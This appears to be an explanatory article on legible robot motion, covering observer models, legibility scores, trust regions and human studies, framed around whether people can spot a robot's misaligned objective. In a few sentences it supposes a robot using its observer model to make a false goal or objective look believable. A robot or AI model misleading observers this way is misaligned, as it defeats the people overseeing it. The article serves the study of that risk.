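# Legible robot behavior: how robots show people their goals and objectives, and whether this exposes misaligned ones

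## How people infer goals from behavior, and why a robot's objective may need to be inferred

Robot behavior is legible when a person watching can tell what the robot is trying to do. Legibility is studied in human–robot interaction, a field that draws on robotics and psychology. An industrial arm that works alone only has to get its parts packed. But when a robot clears a table beside someone, that person watches its motion and draws conclusions from it, as Dragan and Srinivasa pointed out in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014).

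Some researchers have since gone beyond showing people the immediate goal of a movement. They try to show the standard a robot uses to rank its possible actions, so that people can predict what it will do in situations where they haven't seen it act. That standard can also be wrong, and someone who understood it might notice the error.

### Objectives, features, weights and policies

Take a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table where a laptop stands open. The arm could follow countless paths, and its software needs some way to rank them. It does so with an objective, also called a reward function: a formula that gives every path a score, which the robot's behavior then maximizes. A feature is a measurable aspect of behavior, such as the length of the path, the tilt of the cup or the distance to the laptop. A weight is the number that says how much a feature counts. Huang,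 Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, write the objective as a weighted sum:

reward = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

They remark that this form rules nothing out, since a feature can be as complicated as the designer likes.

Suppose the arm can take a short route over the laptop or a long route around it, and two robots of the same make have different weights, one "careful" set and one "hasty" set.

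| Feature | Short route | Long route | Careful weight | Hasty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the path | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Passes over the laptop | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Cup stays upright | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

The careful objective scores the short route at −1 − 3 + 1 = −3 and the long route at −2 + 1 = −1, so the careful robot goes around. The hasty objective scores them at −1 and −2, so the hasty robot goes straight over.

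A policy is the rule that gives the robot's action in each situation. The careful robot's policy, which software computes from the weights, amounts to "go around a laptop if there is one, otherwise go straight". If someone moves the laptop, the robot's path changes but its objective doesn't, so a person who understands the objective can predict the robot's behavior on tables they have never seen.

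If the owner wants coffee kept away from electronics, the hasty robot has a misaligned objective, meaning one that differs from what the people responsible for the robot want in a way that changes its behavior. Nobody could detect the misalignment on an empty table, because both robots take the short route there and keep the cup upright.

### How a wrong objective goes unnoticed

An engineer who tests the arm only on empty tables will approve either robot. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes an experiment with a similar gap between training and use. A designer called Alice programs a robot for a grid world of grass, dirt and a target. Her objective does well in training, where there is no lava, and the robot then goes into a world that has lava. Alice wants the robot to stay out of the lava, but she could not have learned from training whether her objective would keep it out.

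Instead of setting weights by hand, engineers often have the robot infer them from examples of a person doing the task. Inferring an objective from observed behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and its errors can be just as hard to notice as those in hand-set weights. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee. The person cares about the laptop nearby but concentrates on keeping the cup level and avoiding collisions, so the cup's distance from the laptop varies between examples. The examples don't show whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just busy with the cup, and the trained robot keeps the coffee upright but passes too close to the laptop.

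Sometimes the error is in the feature rather than its weight. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot arm that has learned a distance-to-laptop feature with the laptop in one position. If someone moves the laptop and a person then pushes the arm away from the new position, none of the arm's features can account for the push.

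At least for driving, reading the formula for an objective has not been enough to tell whether it is sound. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks for objectives, applied them to ones that other researchers had published for self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating such objectives apart from those manual checks. It also judged one of the checks, whether the objective unintentionally encourages bad behavior, impractical to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving. These experts had the formula, while someone sitting next to a robot arm has to infer the objective from its motion alone.

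### Reading goals from motion

People are practiced at interpreting motion, and they start in infancy. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) summarizes an experiment in which infants watched a small circle on a screen repeatedly approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it moved in a straight line, even though they had seen only the jump before. Csibra and Gergely interpret the longer looking as a sign that the jump no longer fit the infants' expectations. They explain this by a principle of rational action, which holds that a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. The jump was the shortest path to the large circle only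 while the rectangle was in the way.

Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, argue that one-year-olds apply this principle without attributing thoughts or wishes to whatever is moving. Their 1998 article mentions another study in which infants interpreted shapes the same way even when the shapes had no cues of life or agency. If they are right, an observer can see a goal in a machine's path without believing that the machine has a mind. The evidence is indirect, however. Csibra and Gergely concede that they cannot show that infants attribute no mental states, and Liu and Spelke (2016) still considered the origins of the ability an open question.

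Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation and compared its results with adults' judgments. They treat the observer as someone who knows how an efficient agent would plan and runs that planning backwards, from the actions to the goal. Sixteen people watched short films, 99 in all, of a dot moving through a maze toward one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each film stopped partway, and the viewer rated how likely each goal was. In the model, each step carries a penalty until the agent arrives, so an efficient agent takes the shortest path, with some allowance for error. The predictions of the best-fitting version, in which agents mostly keep one goal but occasionally switch, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings.

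That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a crude rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved toward, reached 0.96. For most of the films, the two models' predictions were too similar to tell apart. The informative films had a wall with a gap that would have been a shortcut to B. When the dot went around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at moments when the dot's latest steps fit both, because they took the unused shortcut as evidence against B. Under the crude rule, A and B were about equally likely. When Baker and colleagues asked another sixteen people to judge earlier moments of a path in hindsight, the fits were 0.95 for the planning model and 0.91 for the crude rule.

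So people seem to weigh what an agent could have done but didn't, at least in mazes. The viewers also had help that a robot's owner lacks. The cover story described the agents as intelligent aliens with goals, and letters on the screen marked every possible goal.

### The noisy-rational model

Roboticists who want to predict what an observer will conclude use nearly the same mathematics. The noisy-rational model assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely, but not certain:

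P(behavior | objective) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The left side is the probability of the behavior given the objective. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right side by its sum over all available behaviors gives the probability. The number β sets how closely behavior follows reward. At β = 0 every behavior is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the behavior with the highest reward. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, trace the formula both to maximum-entropy methods in IRL and to models of human behavior in cognitive science.

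An observer who has seen the behavior needs the opposite probability, that of the objective given the behavior. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(objective | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | objective) × P(objective)

The last term is the prior, which is what the observer believed beforehand.

Suppose an observer knows the arm is either careful or hasty, thinks the two equally likely, and sees it take the long route. With β = 1, a careful arm takes that route with probability exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−3)), about 0.88, and a hasty arm takes it with probability exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−1)), about 0.27. Because the priors are equal, they cancel, and the probability that the arm is careful rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. Seeing the arm take the long route a second time would raise it to about 0.91.

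On an empty table the laptop term drops out. The careful objective gives 0 for the short route and −1 for the long one, and the hasty objective gives −1 and −2. In both cases the short route is better by 1, so both robots take it with the same probability, about 0.73, and the observer's belief stays at 0.5 however many trips the robot makes. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a highway with no other cars nearby, which holds its lane at the speed limit however it trades safety against speed. Even when the laptop is there, the observer can't infer the weight on keeping the cup upright, because both routes keep it upright and the feature adds the same amount to each.

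Assuming even prior odds makes the observer's task easier. An owner who trusts the manufacturer might give only a 1 percent chance that the robot is hasty. If the robot then carries the cup over the laptop, the same arithmetic raises that to about 6 percent. A second pass raises it to 28 percent and a third to 70 percent, so the robot has carried coffee over the laptop three times before the owner thinks it is probably hasty. An owner who has never imagined a robot that ignores laptops in effect gives that possibility a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. This seriously limits what people can learn by watching, because misaligned objectives are often ones that nobody had thought of.

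In the usual form of IRL, a machine infers a person's objective from the person's behavior. Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that a person infers the robot's objective. They assume that the robot knows its objective and acts on it exactly, but that the person's inference is noisy because the person may not be able to tell the best path from a slightly worse one. They show that one version of this assumption leads to the same exponential formula. Their standard for success is modest, since the person needs a feel for the objective's trade-offs but doesn't have to be able to write the objective down.

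The value of β then describes the observer, and it may vary. In the hindsight experiment by Baker and colleagues, people's ratings fitted a lower β than in the first experiment, as though they took the dots to be more erratic. This may be partly because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, but the task was probably harder too. A robot that relies on an observer model, a mathematical model of how a person draws conclusions from its behavior, has to guess β.

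### What a robot might convey

A robot with an observer model can choose its behavior based on what a person will conclude from it. It could use the same calculation to encourage a false conclusion, because the formulas don't require the objective it makes more believable to be its real one.

The simplest thing for a robot to convey is its immediate goal, such as which of two cups its arm is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion legible when it lets an observer infer that goal quickly and confidently. They distinguish it from predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. An observer who knows the goal still knows little about the objective behind it, since the careful robot and the hasty robot may be carrying the same cup to the same coaster.

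To convey the objective itself, a robot has to show how it will trade one feature against another in situations the person has not seen. A single movement is rarely enough. The person needs examples from situations where different objectives lead to different behavior, and these situations may not come up in an ordinary day.

A robot can also convey what it has learned, what it is unsure of, or what it cannot do. Merker and colleagues have their robot name the features it is uncertain about, and they cite earlier work on motion that expresses a robot's inability to complete a task. A user study in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is needed. Ten people worked with a robot arm that began every task with a wrong objective; in one task it carried a cup over a laptop. Participants could push the arm onto a better path. In one condition,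 the arm adjusted its weights after a push and replanned the rest of the task. In the other, it gave way and then returned to its old path. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning arm 5.10 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.70 for the arm that didn't learn. They did not find the learning arm significantly more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it "would seem to fall into another mode".

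Before each task, the experimenters showed those ten people the arm's original path and the correct one and told them to fix the difference, so they did not have to discover the problem themselves. The hasty robot's owner does. She has to see the arm in a situation where the laptop matters, infer that the laptop has no weight in the arm's objective, and recognize that this is not what she wanted, all before the coffee spills. Experiments can test whether a robot that conveys its goal, its objective or the gaps in its learning helps people catch a misaligned objective in time.

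## A robot arm reaching for one of two objects

A person and a robot are clearing a table together, and two objects remain. When the robot's arm starts to move, the person wants to know early which object it is reaching for so that she can take the other. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legible motion, which makes the robot's intentions clear, from predictable motion, which matches what people expect. Roboticists had often treated the two as one property, and many descriptions of legible motion had presented it as a by-product of predictable motion.

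Predictability involves inferring the motion from the goal, while legibility involves inferring the goal from the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. People write their diaries in their usual handwriting, which their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the note.

If the objects are at opposite ends of the table, a straight reach is both predictable and legible, since it points at only one of them. If they are close together, the straight paths to them begin almost identically. An observer who knows the goal sees the motion she expected, but one who doesn't may have to wait until the hand has nearly arrived to tell which object it is reaching for. Curving away from the other object can make the goal clear sooner, but it surprises the observer who already knew the goal. This conflict is worst in crowded scenes, where people also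 most need help telling the goals apart.

### From part of a path to a goal

The observer model behind both properties assigns a cost to every path. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so a robot that maximizes reward also minimizes cost. The model uses the cost the observer expects the arm to minimize, which may differ from the one the arm's software uses. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and paths become exponentially less likely as their cost rises, as in the noisy-rational model.

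To get from a partly finished path to a goal, Dragan and Srinivasa apply Bayes' rule to goals instead of objectives:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The prior is the same for every goal if the observer has no reason to favor one. The term before it takes more work, because the observer has seen only the beginning of a path. Imagine every path the hand could take from its starting point to the goal, each with a weight of exp(−cost). The probability of the observed beginning is the share of the total weight that belongs to paths that begin that way. Costs add up along a path, so the weight of each of those paths splits into one factor for the stretch the hand has covered and another for the stretch ahead:

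P(path so far | goal) = exp(−cost so far) × (sum of exp(−cost) over all ways to finish) ÷ (sum of exp(−cost) over all whole paths)

Both sums run over infinitely many paths. A standard approximation, Laplace's method, replaces each sum with the weight of its single cheapest path times a constant, and the constants drop out if the cost is a quadratic function. That leaves

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−cost so far − lowest cost still to go) ÷ exp(−lowest cost of a whole path) × P(goal)

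The three costs combine into one number, which could be called the extra cost:

extra cost = cost so far + lowest cost still to go − lowest cost of a whole path

A goal's extra cost is what the arm has already wasted if that goal is its real one, even with no further detours. The higher the extra cost, the less likely it is that the arm is reaching for that goal.

In this example, the hand starts at (0, 0), object A is at (−3, 10) and object B is at (3, 10). The cost is the length of the path, which makes the arithmetic easy, though the formula is only approximate for this cost. The straight path to either object is 10.44 long. The arm's goal is B. It can go straight there, passing through (0.75, 2.5) a quarter of the way along, or it can first swing right to (2.5, 2.5) and then go straight to B.

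| Position of the hand | Length so far | Left to go if A | Left to go if B | Extra cost if A | Extra cost if B | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 2.5), straight path | 2.61 | 8.39 | 7.83 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.64 |
| (2.5, 2.5), detour | 3.54 | 9.30 | 7.52 | 2.40 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

On the straight path, the arm has travelled no extra distance if its goal is B and only 0.56 extra if its goal is A. With equal priors, P(B) is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.56)), or about 0.64. At the detour point, P(B) is exp(−0.61) / (exp(−0.61) + exp(−2.40)), or about 0.86. The whole detour is 11.05 long, about 6 percent more than the straight path, and it makes the observer fairly confident that the goal is B before the hand has covered a third of the distance.

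These probabilities depend on the unit of length, which plays the same role as β in the noisy-rational model. If the scene were half the size, the quarter-way point on the straight path would give only 0.57, because the extra cost of A would be half as large. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise found that the closer the objects are to the hand, the harder it is to make the motion legible.

### Scoring a whole path and improving it

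By the time the hand touches B, any path has revealed the goal, so what matters is how soon the observer knows. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = sum of (weight × P(true goal | path so far)) ÷ sum of weights

The published version replaces the sums with integrals over time, and the weight can be the time remaining. An example with three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1, is enough to show how the score works. It assumes that the hand rises at the same steady rate on both paths.

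| Height of the hand | Weight | P(B) on the straight path | P(B) on the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Legibility score | | 0.75 | 0.90 |

About three quarters of the difference in score comes from the first row. The predictability score is exp(−cost), so the same detour lowers it.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still defines legibility with the formula and illustrates the trade-off with two adjacent targets.

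*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes software that uses the legibility score to generate a path, not just to compare existing ones. The software starts from the most predictable path, stored as a list of positions. It calculates how a small shift in each position would change the score, moves the path in the direction that raises the score, spreads each local change smoothly over the neighboring positions, and repeats. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, explains that each step moves the path in the direction that best shortens the way to the real goal and away from the direction that would best shorten the way to any other goal. If the software were given a false goal to favor, the same steps would produce a path that misleads the observer.

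When the two objects are side by side, the resulting path bulges outward on the side of the object the robot is reaching for. Animators use similar exaggeration, which is one of the twelve principles that Disney's animators set down. Some earlier roboticists had programmed animation principles into their robots by hand, but Dragan and Srinivasa did not program exaggeration into their software. The optimization produced it because an exaggerated path makes the other object a less plausible target.

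The closer together the objects are, the further the path has to bulge from a straight line. If three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the most legible path is straight, because a bulge to either side would suggest a neighboring object. This makes the middle object hard to signal through motion.

Making a robot's goal clearer can bring the robot closer to obstacles. In one scene in *Generating Legible Motion*, the observer expects the robot to keep its distance from an obstacle, and the cost function includes a penalty for coming too close. The optimizer still moves the path much nearer to the obstacle than the observer would expect, in order to distinguish the two goals. If the obstacle were the laptop and the arm were carrying coffee, a path that made the arm's destination clearer could also be more dangerous, and could make a robot whose objective includes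 protecting laptops look as if it didn't.

### What people saw in the two kinds of motion

Dragan and Srinivasa describe the experiment that tested whether the two properties conflict for human viewers. The team recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them videos of a reach for one of two objects close together. The videos used three "characters": a dot on a screen, a human actor, and HERB, a two-armed mobile robot. Each character had a predictable path and a more legible one.

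The experimenters tried to vary only the path. They kept HERB's timing, elbow and finger movements identical in both videos, and cropped out the actor's head so that gaze would not reveal the goal. HERB's two paths did not differ much on the theory's measures. The legible path scored 0.67 for legibility and 0.42 for predictability, while the other scored 0.63 and 0.54.

To measure legibility, the experimenters told viewers to stop the video as soon as they knew which object the character was reaching for. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Each viewer in this part saw only one video, since the goal was always the same object. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing at random times would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two types of path was statistically significant, but path type accounted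 for only about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

A weakness of that score is that it counts a wrong early guess as if the viewer would never have corrected it. The team therefore also estimated the chance of a correct answer at each moment, assuming that everyone starts with a 50 percent chance and knows the goal by the end. The legible paths did better throughout. Their advantage was clear for the dot and for HERB but weaker for the human actor. People who watched the actor usually answered correctly but took longer, and the researchers suspected that even slightly odd movement by a human makes viewers hesitate.

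To measure predictability, the experimenters told other viewers which object was the goal, asked them to imagine and draw the path they expected, and then showed them both videos. The viewers rated on a seven-point scale how well each path matched their expectation. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average, again an effect of about 2 percent. The difference was statistically significant for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa also count the human actor as a success, but the p-value they print for that comparison is 0.28, which is far from significant unless they misplaced a digit.

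HERB was an exception, because viewers found the path designed to be legible at least as predictable as the one designed to be predictable. When they drew the path they expected, some drew straight lines and others drew curves. The experimenters then asked five more people, none with a technical background, how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle and why, and got five different answers. Two expected the hand to swing around, one because it was so big that it might otherwise knock over the other object, and one because a robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, a fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object for support.

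So the theory used the wrong cost function for HERB, and no single cost function would have suited all five people. Dragan and Srinivasa blame the study's small effects mainly on this difficulty. Legibility is affected too, because the goal probabilities depend on the same cost function. A robot that misjudges what a person considers efficient will also misjudge which detours would inform that person.

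In the answers about the other object, two people expected a robot to swing wide to avoid hitting something. The optimizer produces the same wide path to signal a goal, so a viewer could mistake a legible curve for evidence that the arm gives a high weight to keeping clear of objects. Making the goal clearer may therefore make the objective harder to infer.

All of this took place on video, so viewers could easily stop the action and answer. That is harder with a physical robot. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a study in which 15 people steered a real arm toward one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. In simulation, the experimenters had interrupted the arm midway to ask about its goal. They chose not to do this with the real arm because stopping it would have disrupted the interaction and made it less safe.

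Later studies have nonetheless supported the basic finding. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better, and others in which it made people feel safer, more comfortable or more trusting. It adds that researchers know little about how legible motion affects the corrections people give a robot, which are one way a person could fix a wrong objective.

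### Can people learn what to expect?

If people expect the robot to minimize different cost functions, the robot could try to learn each person's from examples, or people could get used to the robot's. Dragan explored the second option. She first repeated the comparison of HERB's two paths with 16 people who had already watched HERB make a predictable reach for an object in a different place. This time, 70 percent said the predictable path better matched what they expected. The sample was small, but the result suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from people never having seen the robot move.

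Longer training helped, but only partly. In further experiments, people watched a series of example movements and then chose how they thought HERB would move in a new situation. When HERB moved in a fairly natural way, they chose correctly 77 percent of the time after training. When it moved less naturally, training raised accuracy from 34 percent, about chance, to 48 percent. When the options included the more natural movement, slightly more people chose it than chose the kind they had been trained on.

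Training people with 21 examples instead of 13 left their accuracy about the same, and with 29 examples it fell to 38 percent. Dragan suggests that with so many examples people may have formed a more general but less accurate idea of how the robot moves, though she doesn't rule out chance.

Another of her experiments measured how close people were willing to stand to HERB while it reached for something. The 16 participants were asked to get as close as possible while staying confident that the arm would not hit them. After watching the example movements, they stood about 7 inches closer than before, but five of the eight who had seen the natural motion and three of the eight who had seen the less natural one now stood too close.

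The rise in the number of people who stood too close was only marginally significant, and Dragan treats it with caution. But it led her to suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, because it would keep people from trusting the robot too much. Watching HERB had given people a better general idea of how it moves, but it had also made them more confident than they should have been. An owner who has watched a robot long enough to feel that she understands its objective could become overconfident in the same way.

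### When the score rewards bizarre motion

The legibility score is an average of probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, but it can keep rising toward 1 as the hand takes longer detours. In the worked example, if the hand swings out to (10, 2.5) before turning back toward B, the probability at that point is 0.991 and the path is about twice as long as the straight one. If it swings out to (20, 2.5), the probability is 0.996 and the path is nearly four times as long. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, in a scene with two goals and a cost based on squared speed, every further shift away from the wrong object raises the score. The optimizer therefore never reaches a best path, and the cost of the motion grows without limit.

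This follows from the formula for the goal probability. The cost so far enters the calculation equally for A and B, so it cancels when the modeled observer compares the two goals. Only the hand's current position matters, however absurd its route. At (20, 2.5), the extra cost is about 28 if the arm is reaching for B and 34 if it is reaching for A. Both goals explain the motion very poorly, but an observer who has to choose between them will choose B with near certainty because its extra cost is lower.

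A real person might also decide that the robot has broken down or is after something else entirely. Suppose the observer in the example also considers "something else", and gives it a fixed weight of 0.05 on the scale where a goal with no extra cost has a weight of 1. A modest detour still helps this observer, raising the probability of B from 0.62 at the quarter-way point of the straight path to 0.79 at the detour point (2.5, 2.5). But a huge detour, to (10, 2.5), lowers it to below 0.001, because "something else" is then by far the best explanation. The weight of 0.05 is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it much.

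The optimizer cannot account for that third explanation, so it keeps raising the score. This is a small case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it measured. The legibility score agreed with viewers' judgments when the researchers used it to compare ordinary paths, but that did not guarantee it would agree on paths an optimizer found by pushing the score as high as possible.

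### The trust region and its tests

Dragan and Srinivasa dealt with this by adding a constraint:

maximize legibility, subject to cost ≤ limit

They call the set of paths within the limit a trust region, because they trust the observer model only there. The optimizer behaves as before until the path reaches the limit. The software then cancels the part of each step that would push the path's cost above the limit, but the path can still change shape. Dragan describes the trust region as an approximate way to keep "something else" from becoming too probable. The researchers didn't add this missing explanation to the observer model, and they acknowledge that the constraint doesn't fix the model.

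The researchers expected legibility to rise with the limit and then fall, because too low a limit leaves the path ambiguous and too high a limit allows the bizarre motion. They made videos of a dot moving toward one of two goals, with limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and one video of the predictable path. They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses after discarding incomplete answers and those from people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they recognized the goal.

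The results supported the first half of the prediction. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable path, and the limit accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 2 percent in the earlier study. The average score was highest at a limit of 40 and did not fall significantly beyond that, even at 320.

Dragan and Srinivasa looked at individual scores and found that hardly anyone had stopped the most extreme video in the middle. Viewers either guessed the goal at the start or waited until the dot was about to arrive. The measure recorded when a viewer guessed, so it could not capture any confusion that set in after an early guess.

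The researchers therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people, using only the predictable path and the paths with limits of 40 and 320. Each person watched the first half of a video, named the goal, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They also rated how strongly they believed that the dot was heading for neither goal. Accuracy and confidence were both highest for the path with a limit of 40. Viewers of the path with a limit of 320 were less confident and significantly more inclined to believe that the dot was going to neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa report a p-value of 0.45 for their direct comparison of confidence, but this must be a mistake, because the test result they give corresponds to about 0.02.

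The follow-up is good evidence that extreme motion confuses people, but it doesn't show how often they would be confused unprompted, because it asked them directly whether the dot might be going elsewhere. The first study hadn't raised that possibility. Unlike a dot on a screen, a full-sized arm has an elbow and weight and can knock things over, so a wide swing might alarm people well before it reached the equivalent of 320.

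The best limit of 40 also applies only to that one scene and cost function. The researchers found it by testing people, and a household robot could hardly run such tests for every table it clears. Dragan and Srinivasa list choosing the limit as an unsolved problem, and suggest a robot might learn it from its user or base it on how ambiguous the scene is. They also thought human-like movement called for a tighter limit, given how easily viewers of the human actor lost confidence.

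Newer methods have not removed the problem. Many researchers now train a model to produce legible motion instead of deriving the steps by hand. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes one example, Legibility Diffuser, which has a setting for how strongly the motion favors legibility. Someone has to tune that setting by hand, and the system does not account for how ambiguous the scene is.

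In the follow-up, viewers who suspected that the dot was heading for neither goal were wrong, because it always went to one of the two. With a misaligned robot, that suspicion might be correct. A cleaning robot could be reaching past both cups for a medicine bottle that nobody had considered a possible target, and the person beside it would benefit from noticing. The observer model can't represent this suspicion because it contains only the goals its designer listed, and the trust region limits the robot to motions that are less likely to raise it. This is sensible when the real goal is on the list, but otherwise a robot that optimizes this score can at best make a wrong goal look more likely.

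## Legible robots in corridors, shared control and task plans

Unlike someone guessing a reaching arm's goal from a video, a person who meets a robot head-on in a hallway has to act on her guess within seconds. She mostly needs to know which side the robot will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested what a robot should signal in such an encounter and whether the signal still helps a distracted person.

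### Signaling a side

The observer model is close to the one for reaching arms. The person considers several possible intents and judges each by the cost of the robot's motion toward it:

P(intent | motion so far) = exp(−cost for that intent ÷ λ) ÷ sum of exp(−cost ÷ λ) over all intents

λ represents inattention and corresponds to 1/β in the noisy-rational model, so a higher λ means a less certain observer.

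A robot's intent can be a side of the hallway as well as a destination. Goyal and colleagues gave each side a cost by placing one imaginary marker to the left of the robot's destination and another to the right. Suppose the markers are half a meter to either side of a point 5 meters ahead, and the robot has moved 1 meter forward and 30 centimeters to the right. The robot is now 7.4 centimeters closer to the right marker than to the left one. If the cost is the remaining distance to each marker, an attentive observer with λ = 0.02 gives the right side a probability of 0.98. The probability is 0.68 with λ = 0.1 and 0.52 with λ = 1, so a very distracted observer learns almost nothing from the swerve.

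The robot can't plan its whole path in advance, because the person is moving too. Its software uses model predictive control, which means that it plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. Twenty times a second, it simulates 250 possible motions over the next three seconds, assuming that the person will keep walking at the same velocity. It favors the motions with the lowest cost:

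cost = functional cost − weight × P(true intent | motion)

The functional cost covers safety, obstacles and progress toward the destination. The weight decreases steadily over the three seconds, so early clarity counts most, as in the legibility score for robot arms.

The researchers compared five versions of this controller. One signaled which end of the hallway the robot was heading for. Another signaled a passing side that the experimenters assigned at random. An adaptive version predicted which side the person would take and signaled the other. A version called social momentum calculated how the robot and the person were rotating around each other and reinforced the passing side that was emerging. The last version had no legibility term. A passing side matters only during the encounter and reveals nothing about the robot's errand, so a robot heading to the wrong room could pass just as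 smoothly.

### What the walkers did and what they reported

The researchers built the hallway, 2 meters wide and 5.8 meters long, from room dividers in their lab. Forty-five people from a university, aged 22 on average, played factory inspectors who walked back and forth putting stickers on easels at either end. The robot always came the other way, at no more than 0.33 meters per second. Each person made six crossings with each of the five versions.

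| What the robot signaled | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Conflict-resolution time (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side, by social momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Side, adapted to the person | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Side, assigned at random | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

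People changed speed less abruptly when the robot signaled a side than when it signaled its destination or nothing. But participants rated only the adaptive version and social momentum as more competent than the controller with no legibility term. One participant complained that the robot that chose a side at random "didn't adapt to my walking style".

The destination version gave participants little new information, because the robot always headed for the end of the hallway they were coming from and they already knew where it was going. The most legible path was also the most efficient one, straight down the hallway, and participants said that the robot "took the same path I was moving". The result is a good reason not to signal destinations in hallways, but it is weaker evidence about an open lobby, where a robot might be heading anywhere.

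Participants rated their agreement with the statement that they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the five versions. Some may have taken the statement to be about the destination, which was obvious every time.

Goyal and colleagues calculated the last two columns of the table from the recorded paths, in an analysis they had not planned. At each moment, they worked out how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current velocity. The conflict-resolution time is how long before the closest approach this predicted gap rose above 0.8 meters and stayed above it. They interpret a long time as a sign that the person understood early which way the robot would pass.

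It could also mean that the robot got out of the way early. The gap widens whichever of the two turns aside, and the robot did more of the avoiding in the versions with long times. The researchers ruled out another explanation, that people just prefer a robot that keeps to the customary side. The two passed on the same side in 69 percent of all encounters, but the robot that picked its side at random did so only about half the time and still resolved conflicts sooner than the one that signaled nothing. The random-side robot also moved aside, however, so the study can't fully separate the effect of informing people from that of making room for them.

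For the second experiment, another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They met only three versions of the robot, which used the adaptive controller, social momentum or the controller with no legibility term. The researchers found no evidence that the effect of any version differed between this group and the first, although they had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones. Distracted people changed speed significantly less abruptly beside the social momentum robot than beside the one with no legibility term. Conflict-resolution times were again longer with both legible versions, and people's ratings of the three versions did not differ significantly.

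The distraction was fairly mild. It roughly doubled people's ratings of mental demand and slowed their walking from 1.11 to 0.96 meters per second, but 91 percent of them still answered every question correctly. According to the observer model, a truly inattentive person would learn nothing from the robot's motion. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people respond to movement at the edge of their attention without working out what it means. They leave having the robot estimate λ and adjust its motion to future work.

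### Filling tea orders with a robot

An earlier study of a robot arm had found the same gap between what people do and what they report. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with HERB, the two-armed robot from the reaching videos. HERB reached for one of several colored cups, and each person had to work out which one and fetch the ingredients of that color.

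Besides predictable and legible motion, HERB used a third kind, functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. The software found it by trying random movements until a chain of them led to the cup. The researchers generated a few such paths and used the least legible one, so functional motion was a weak baseline.

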